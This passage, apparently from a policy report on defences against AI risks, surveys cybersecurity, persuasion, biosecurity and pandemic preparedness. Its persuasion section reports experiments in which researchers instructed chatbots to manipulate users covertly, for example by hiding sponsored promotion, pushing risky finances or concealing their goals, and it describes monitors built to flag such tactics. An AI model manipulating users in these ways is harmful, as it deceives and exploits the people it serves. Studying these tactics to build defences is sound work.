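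The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their adoption of these standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs.

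Withholding the methods gives everyone else time to switch, but nobody knows how much. Two companies made the discovery independently, so a third could too. If developers elsewhere are eight months behind, they might find the weaknesses by August 2027, only a few months after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished switching. Organisations that have not yet listed where they use the old algorithms could easily take longer.

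### What the year implies for the three views

The cryptography case is good evidence for preparing ahead. Cryptographers wrote the new standards because they feared quantum computers, and the same work now protects against a danger from AI that few of them had in mind. The standards are an unusually clear example of the measures MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, which help with many different surprises.

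Governments and companies could also have helped open-source maintainers years ago by paying for more of them, without knowing when a model like Mythos would arrive. Other work was better left until AI could do it. Translating old code into Rust or proving it secure would have cost far more by hand in 2023 than it does with AI now.

Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the British finding that familiar defences would have stopped nearly all the attacks. The months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro also fit their estimate that restrictions delay wide access only briefly. Mozilla's repairs show how much a capable defender can gain from the tools attackers use. But effective defences do not protect organisations that have not adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that damage will fall once defenders use AI remains untested, because attacks were still rising at the end of the year.

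Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview supports a modest version of pacing. It gave partners nine weeks with the model before any public release, and they used the time to repair important software. A longer delay would have let maintainers clear more of their backlog, but it would have done less against the autumn attacks, since many of the attackers used cheap models that were already available.

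The benefit of a delay also depends on how long the defence takes. An attentive maintainer can fix a serious flaw well within the eight-month buffer. The Great Refactor would take about 40 months, from IFP's proposal in August 2026 to the end of 2029, so even with the buffer and a further year of slowdown it would finish about 20 months too late. Faster installation of existing fixes, multi-factor login and offline backups would protect most hospitals and small public agencies sooner than any slowdown governments are now discussing.

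## How strongly AI persuades people, and which defences work

AI can do harm by changing what people believe, buy or vote for. Defenders have little time left to prepare, because models that anyone can use are already highly persuasive. Researchers have tested several defences by exposing people to persuasive AI with and without them. Telling people they were dealing with an AI barely changed how much it persuaded them, but telling them what it was trying to do cut its effect on political opinions roughly in half.

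### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what somebody thinks or does, and it can work through reasons the person can examine. Manipulation avoids that examination. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) describe it in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* as influence that hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements. A chatbot is persuading when it openly argues for a pension reform and gives its evidence. If it claims to offer neutral financial advice while following a secret instruction to promote risky investments, it is manipulating.

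AI persuasion can also do good. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) A ban on persuasive chatbots would prevent this benefit as well as the harms. Persuasion is often hard to distinguish from manipulation, because a chatbot can mislead people using only true statements if it leaves out the other side.

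### What a single conversation can do

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*, nearly 77,000 British people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive version moved opinions by 15.9 points, but almost 30% of the roughly 22 factual claims it made per conversation were inaccurate.

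Holding back the best models would do little to prevent this. With extra training for persuasion, a small open-weight model became as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A campaign could run such a model itself.

AI also persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They then held typed conversations with paid participants, who rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table compares AI with several groups of human persuaders, with each shift measured against a conversation on a non-political topic.

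| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Most of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still finished about 4 points behind the AI.

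The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write about as little and as slowly as a debater. It normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while debaters needed a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests that its advantage comes mostly from how much information it can supply. A website could impose the same limits on campaign chatbots, but they would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

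People in these conversations were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Most people therefore cannot protect themselves by checking facts during the conversation without help.

AI can also change what people do. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

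Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the shift in political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore most dangerous shortly before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as a vote or a large payment.

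*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### How often people have such conversations

These experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Outside a study, a voter has to start one and keep it going. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks:

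- One group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but ended with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, but a more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

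The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of its users. The researchers had chosen a topic that touches on work, money and AI, and had added economic news to the home screen to create more openings.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. The covert instruction raised the share of people who met the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the approximate effect on the people it reached:

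0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

A remark in a chat about household budgets had about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation on the subject (0.36).

Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have a larger effect, but would also lose more users and be easier to catch.

The average shift across an electorate is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the shift per conversation. If one voter in twenty had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, the average would move by about 1 point, which is enough to matter in a close election. Few people seem to have such conversations at present. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting. That share could rise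 as more people ask chatbots how to vote.

### Steering people who ask for a recommendation

A shopper who asks a chatbot what to buy gives it a chance to persuade that the political chatbot lacked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

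When an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed those books first but described every book neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and fewer than one in four of these readers reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but even fewer readers reported bias.

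The chatbot praised sponsored books, but making the alternatives less appealing seems to have mattered more. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. This is hard to notice because shoppers rarely know how an honest chatbot would have described the other books.

How well covert influence works therefore depends heavily on the situation. It had little effect when the chatbot had to wait for a political topic to come up, but a large effect when users had come for a recommendation. Choosing a cheap novel is a minor decision, however, and people may be more careful when choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment.

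### Why identity labels fail

Many lawmakers have chosen identity disclosure, which means telling people they are dealing with an AI system. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved support by almost 10 points on average. The shift differed by 0.1 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, well within the range of chance.

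The result was the same in live conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot in the last week of July 2026. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

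| What people saw | Average shift in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the label gave people new information in the earlier experiment. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument, while nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet both groups were equally persuaded. Many people apparently don't see AI authorship as a reason to doubt an argument.

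### Why intent disclosure works better

Learning that somebody wants to change your mind gives you a reason for doubt. Psychologists call this awareness persuasion knowledge, and people who have it look for what is missing and think of objections. Intent disclosure provides it by telling people what an AI system has been instructed to make them believe or do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosure made people more aware of the attempt to persuade them and more inclined to argue against the chatbot, but no angrier. They also stayed engaged in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

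A warning about AI persuasion may work without telling people which side the chatbot will argue. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short general warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political opinions by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference, but the experiment was fairly small, so a modest extra benefit could have gone undetected.

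If a general warning works nearly as well as showing people the chatbot's real instructions, protection does not depend on an honest operator. A school or an election authority could give the warning without knowing who runs which chatbot.

Full disclosure cut the AI's persuasive effect by about half, but the remaining 6.3 points are still close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved with no warning. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different issues.

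### Why the "Sponsored" label did so little

The shopping experiment seems to contradict these results. Salvi and colleagues warned one group of readers that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". Of that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of readers who saw no warning or label.

Statistical uncertainty explains part of the conflict. The difference of 5.7 points could be chance, but the published margins of error also allow for a real drop of up to about 12 points, compared with the roughly 20 needed to halve the chatbot's effect. The label may therefore have helped a little, though not nearly as much as disclosure did in the political experiments. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

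The disclosures also differed in content, since a "Sponsored" label describes the product, while the political disclosures described how the chatbot would argue. Salvi and colleagues think readers saw the label but didn't connect it to the advice, so they still treated the chatbot's caveats about other books as impartial. The chatbot also sometimes promoted a book by presenting its sponsorship as a sign of quality.

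Finally, the readers had less reason to resist than the people who talked to Orchinik and Rand's chatbots, which mostly argued against views those people already held. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has no opinion to defend and loses little by accepting a promoted book.

Nobody has yet separated these explanations. A good test would show shoppers the chatbot's actual instructions, including any order to play down other products. If they still followed its advice, the difference would come from shopping itself, not the wording of the label.

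### Warnings during the conversation

People may forget a warning given at the start of a conversation by the time the chatbot tries to manipulate them. Smith and colleagues therefore built DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions. About half used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and began to tag suspicious messages. Users could open a tag to see the flagged phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim.

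Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

The result shows what a nearly perfect detector could achieve, because DISARM did not have to detect anything. It read the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. No outsider would have access to that plan in practice. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

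*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two human judges had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and an AI classifier had 0.01 to 0.11 with the humans. If trained people disagree this much about what counts as manipulation, better software alone will not solve the problem.

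In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a tool that detects manipulation from the text of a chat. A cartoon dog beside the chat barks when a separate open-weight model detects flattery, favouritism towards a brand or one of three other tactics. They tested it with 150 people, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the dog, and 53.7% when they received warnings they could dismiss. Making people write a reply to each warning did not help further.

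This detector's task was easier because the researchers had written instructions for conspicuous tactics. Their two human judges agreed on whether a message contained such a tactic with a kappa of 0.78. The experiment had only about 30 people per group, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

Participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged one. The warnings made them less likely to follow bad advice but did not make them report manipulation more often. A defence can evidently work even if people do not get better at spotting manipulation. People may also get better at spotting manipulation without getting better at resisting it, which makes the evidence for prebunking harder to interpret.

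### Teaching people in advance

Prebunking, also called inoculation, teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them. In the game *Bad News*, for instance, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* tested this approach on Instagram in February 2025 by showing about 376,000 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video used an invented headline that linked yoga to cancer. Later, 60% of the users who had watched at least half of the video could identify emotional manipulation in another headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was about as large five months later.

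The video cost only $8.25 per thousand views, and the campaign took six days. But Instagram did not allow full random assignment, and fewer than 1% of users in either group answered the question. The people who watched the video and then answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also measured whether people recognised a technique, not whether it still worked on them.

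Prebunking has changed beliefs in at least one large experiment. Just before the 2024 American election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave some of 5,432 voters AI-written rebuttals of false claims about voter fraud or voter rolls. All the voters then read real articles making such claims. Those who had seen the rebuttals believed the rumours less, both immediately and in a follow-up after the election. Rebuttals in a plain article worked about as well as those from a chatbot, so election officials would not need a chatbot to use this method.

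There is less evidence that prebunking works against a chatbot that adapts its arguments to the user. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, briefing people on the five tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training made them less susceptible to persuasive AI without reducing their trust in AI. More active training may work better than a briefing, but the two experiments differ too much to be sure.

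### What warnings could cost

Warnings that protect people from a dishonest chatbot can also make an honest one less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to correct common economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, by arguing truthfully for the view most economists hold. Of the 2,144 Americans in the study, those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party changed their minds 28% less than those who read nothing beforehand. Among those warned, 22% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 34% of those who read nothing.

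Politicians could use such warnings to discredit any AI system that contradicts them. To avoid this, a public warning would have to explain how AI can mislead without accusing a particular system of favouring one side. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, but they have not tested whether it makes people reject accurate corrections.

People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, as computer users do with security alerts. Most of the experiments on disclosure and live warnings lasted one short session, so they can't show how quickly this would happen. In computer security, changing a warning's appearance helps people keep noticing it for longer. Showing warnings only before political or financial conversations might also help, but software would have to recognise those conversations.

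The experiments may underestimate how much disclosure protects people, because participants had to exchange a minimum number of messages to complete the study. A voter who learns that a campaign is using a chatbot to change her mind can leave the conversation at any time.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure of this kind is the defence that had no measurable effect on persuasion. The rule also exempts cases where the use of AI is obvious, which may include many chatbots. Labels can have other benefits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't apply to posts and images in a social media feed, where people may not know who or what made them.

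Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions all hold. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

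The law's requirement of significant harm excludes much of the influence in these experiments. A chatbot that secretly pushed savers into ruinous investments could well break the law, but one that persuaded shoppers to choose a different novel almost certainly would not. Covert political argument is a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to show that a small change in opinion had changed a decision and caused serious harm. A campaign chatbot that openly overwhelms voters with one-sided facts would probably be legal.

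The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to intent disclosure. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also explain how they do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but see it as a model for a rule that would. Such a rule could require a campaign to state who runs its chatbot, what the campaign wants the chatbot to persuade people to believe, and what methods of persuasion the chatbot will use.

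The table compares the defences with these rules.

| Defence | Result in experiments | Required by the AI Act or the advertising regulation? | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | No measurable effect on persuasion | Yes, for chatbots | Chatbot providers |
| "Sponsored" label and warning | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance | No, though other EU rules require companies to identify advertising | Online shops and chatbot providers |
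| Intent disclosure | Opinion shift fell from about 13 points to 6.3 | Only in part, and only for political advertisements | Campaigns and companies, under a new law |
| General warning | 48% less change in political opinions | No | Schools, election authorities, makers of browsers and apps |
| Live warning | 78% less change in beliefs with a near-perfect detector | No | Independent software developers |
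| Prebunking | Better recognition of manipulation, less belief in election rumours | No | Public bodies, charities, social media companies |

Campaigns are unlikely to disclose their intent voluntarily. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so an honest campaign would lose support to a secretive one. A legal duty to disclose would put law-abiding campaigns on equal terms, but it would need audits, because an operator could publish harmless instructions and give the chatbot different ones. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in its answers. Velez and colleagues think this would reveal covert persuasion, since a chatbot can influence users only through what it says to them.

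Foreign governments and fraudsters would ignore a disclosure law, so protecting people from them requires defences that do not rely on the operator, such as general warnings, prebunking or a separate program that watches the conversation and gives live warnings. An election authority could publish a general warning within days, and the Instagram campaign shows that a short video can reach hundreds of thousands of people in a week. Live warnings still need a detector that works on subtle manipulation. A new disclosure law could take years, judging by the AI Act.

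## Protection against engineered disease and how long it takes to build

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Protecting people against disease takes longer, because factories have to make vaccines and respirators and people have to deliver them. AI can spread biological knowledge much faster than it can build a factory, so a buffer long enough to patch a software flaw may be too short to prepare for an engineered disease.

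IFP argues that this gives attackers a large advantage. Attackers mostly lack information and practical skill, which AI could supply, while defenders mostly lack manufacturing capacity and infrastructure. Attacks also cost less than defences and take less time to deploy. The least certain step in this argument is that AI could supply practical skill, which Kapoor and Narayanan count among the obstacles attackers will still face.

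### How much AI helps novices

AI models already outscore human experts on written biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. If open-weight models trail by eight months in biology too, they will reach that level around the end of 2026.

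Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

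The AI group got further through almost every stage. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

Some of the failures came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had planned the task correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the lab. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate among people with correct plans to 41%. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad plans. However, the people with workable plans may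 also have been the most able, so better advice might not have helped the others as much.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. People with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

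Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial with 527 teams on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Experts rated the results without knowing which teams had used AI, and of the four areas, biology gave the least cause for concern. The newest evidence is often limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial that tested only planning, covered one pathogen, and had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

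*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. These cases are poor evidence about novices, because the users were working scientists and Anthropic did not claim they meant harm (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026).

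The weak 2025 result is no longer a good reason to delay, because the models tested are now more than a year old. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) against treating inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the eight-week trial with current models would be the most useful new test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

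### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. These checks can stop an attack before the attacker has made the pathogen.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy for researchers with federal life sciences funding. They may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen all but the shortest orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Laboratory machines that print DNA must also block jobs that approved software has not cleared. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

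The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after President Trump ordered it. It replaces a 2024 framework whose stricter second stage would have begun in October 2026, so the change caused a delay of about a year. The new policy also leaves a gap, because an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

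Closing this gap requires a law. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in asking for one, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Two bills would cover private buyers too, but neither has passed, and both expire when the new Congress begins in January. NTI wants a combined bill early in 2027 that gives officials a year to write the rules, so universal screening in the United States is very unlikely to start before 2028.

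Public spending on screening is small. In July the House passed a narrower bill that would authorise $5 million a year for NIST, the US standards agency, to develop screening standards, according to BillTrack50. Even if the Senate also passed it, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. NIST's duties under the November policy also depend on available funding.

Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024 for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the Act to be adopted in 2027. They also estimate that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United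 States.

How long screening will remain effective is uncertain. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would still have a 28% chance of missing it. Monrad and colleagues add that AI agents may already get past many screening procedures. Their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, is paying for better software, but they accept that they may someday have to prioritise screening less.

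### Detecting an outbreak early

If screening fails, the next defence is to notice the outbreak quickly. A normal laboratory test checks for one known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Samples can come from wastewater, arriving travellers or hospital patients.

If infections double every three days, responding two weeks earlier means facing an outbreak about 25 times smaller (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). An early warning helps only if health officials trust it and have the means to act on it.

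IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, to spend $80 million a year on adding this kind of sequencing to its existing surveillance. The CDC's waste-water programme cost about $125 million in 2025, and the administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting it to about $25 million, a reduction larger than the annual cost of IFP's plan.

Because collection sites already exist, the CDC could start sequencing at some of them within months. A national system would take longer, since it also needs laboratories, trained analysts and agreement on what should trigger an alarm. Britain announced in 2024 that it would expand hospital sequencing of respiratory infections from 10 sites to as many as 30. That same year, the EU adopted a directive that provides for health monitoring of urban waste water, with national laws due by July 2027. Neither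 step guarantees that officials will sequence samples often enough to catch an unfamiliar pathogen early.

### Stockpiles of respirators and medicines

A well-fitting respirator filters the air a person breathes, so it works against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. If nurses, power workers and delivery drivers have respirators on the first day of an outbreak, essential services can continue while scientists work on a vaccine. If a reusable respirator costs $30, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost a government $1.5 billion, plus storage, spare filters and replacements.

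Congress gave the Strategic National Stockpile, the American reserve of emergency medical supplies, $980 million for 2024. That money also has to cover medicines and vaccines, so a respirator purchase on this scale would need new funding. IFP asks for steady funding to build reserves before a pandemic but does not name a sum. Manufacturers could probably fill much of a large order within a year in normal times, but during an outbreak countries would be competing to buy from the same factories.

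Medicines are harder to stockpile because most work against only a few pathogens. The EU secured 665,000 doses of a bird flu vaccine for a group of countries in June 2024, and Britain bought 5 million doses that December. These would help against a related strain of flu, but an attacker could choose something else. IFP therefore wants the government to promise to buy antivirals that work against many viruses, which would give companies a reason to develop them. Developing and testing such a drug usually takes years, even if AI shortens the search for promising molecules.

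### Keeping factories ready

Vaccines for a new pathogen arrive after the outbreak starts. In the COVID-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. After approval, factories need time to make enough doses for everyone.

A standby factory shortens the manufacturing delay. Its owner keeps staff trained and equipment working, often by making other products, and switches to making the new vaccine in an emergency. The government pays for this readiness every year, even if no pandemic comes.

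In 2023, the European Commission agreed to pay up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year, or about 50 cents per dose of capacity. Britain made a ten-year agreement with the vaccine company Moderna, which started building a plant in Oxfordshire in 2023 and opened it in 2025. Reserving an existing plant can therefore take months, while building a new one takes about two years even with a willing company and government support.

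The United States has moved partly in the opposite direction. In August 2025, its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new pathogen. IFP asks Congress for lasting funding for standby manufacturing, again without giving a figure.

### Cleaning indoor air

Many dangerous pathogens could spread through the air indoors. Ventilation and filters remove some of them, and newer methods such as far-UVC lamps could help further. These lamps give off ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs and appears safe for people in the room at low doses. Unlike a vaccine, such equipment works before anyone notices an outbreak, and it could also reduce colds and flu.

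IFP wants large trials of far-UVC and glycol vapours, both of which inactivate airborne germs, followed by financial incentives for building owners. It would use the trial results to update ASHRAE Standard 241, a 2023 American engineering standard for reducing airborne infection that is voluntary unless a local building code adopts it. England and the EU have rules on monitoring air quality in many new non-residential buildings, though monitoring alone does not remove pathogens.

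Installation would take longest. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so equipping 500,000 a year would take almost 12 years, in addition to the time for trials. Starting with hospitals, care homes, schools and transport hubs would give much of the benefit sooner. Workers could install ordinary filters without waiting for the trials.

### What could be ready by when

The table gives rough estimates of what could be ready if governments approved the money in early 2027, and the main uncertainty is whether they will approve it.

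| Safeguard | Within one year | Within three years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Orders by federally funded American researchers | All American orders, and EU orders if the proposed law passes on time | Nearly all orders worldwide |
| Early warning | Sequencing at some existing sites | A national system in the US or UK | Reliable coverage of poorer countries |
| Stockpiles | Respirators for health workers | Respirators for other essential workers | New antivirals that work against many viruses |
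| Manufacturing | Contracts with existing plants | New standby plants | Enough capacity to supply the whole world quickly |
| Cleaner air | Filters in some hospitals and care homes | Results from trials of newer methods | Equipment in most public buildings |

Suppose a frontier model released in January 2027 gave novices substantial practical help, and an open-weight model matched it eight months later. Only some of the measures in the first column would be ready by September. Slowing development by another year would leave time for all of them and perhaps for a law covering every American DNA order, but not for new antivirals or clean air in most buildings. Governments have to start on the last two well before a trial shows that AI gives novices dangerous skills.

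Respirators are the best early purchase, because they protect people even if screening fails and nobody has identified the pathogen. Early warning costs far less and can start on a small scale, but without respirators and standby factories, officials would mostly just learn sooner about an outbreak they could do little to stop. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, also see strong defences and the ability to trace an attack as ways to deter one. Deterrence is more likely to work on a government that fears retaliation than on a person who doesn't expect to survive.

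## Support for workers if jobs disappear quickly

A government can send money much faster than it can build a vaccine factory, provided it knows whom to pay. AI may make that hard to know. The clearest change so far is that companies are hiring fewer young people, but most income support is for people who have lost a job.

### What the employment figures show

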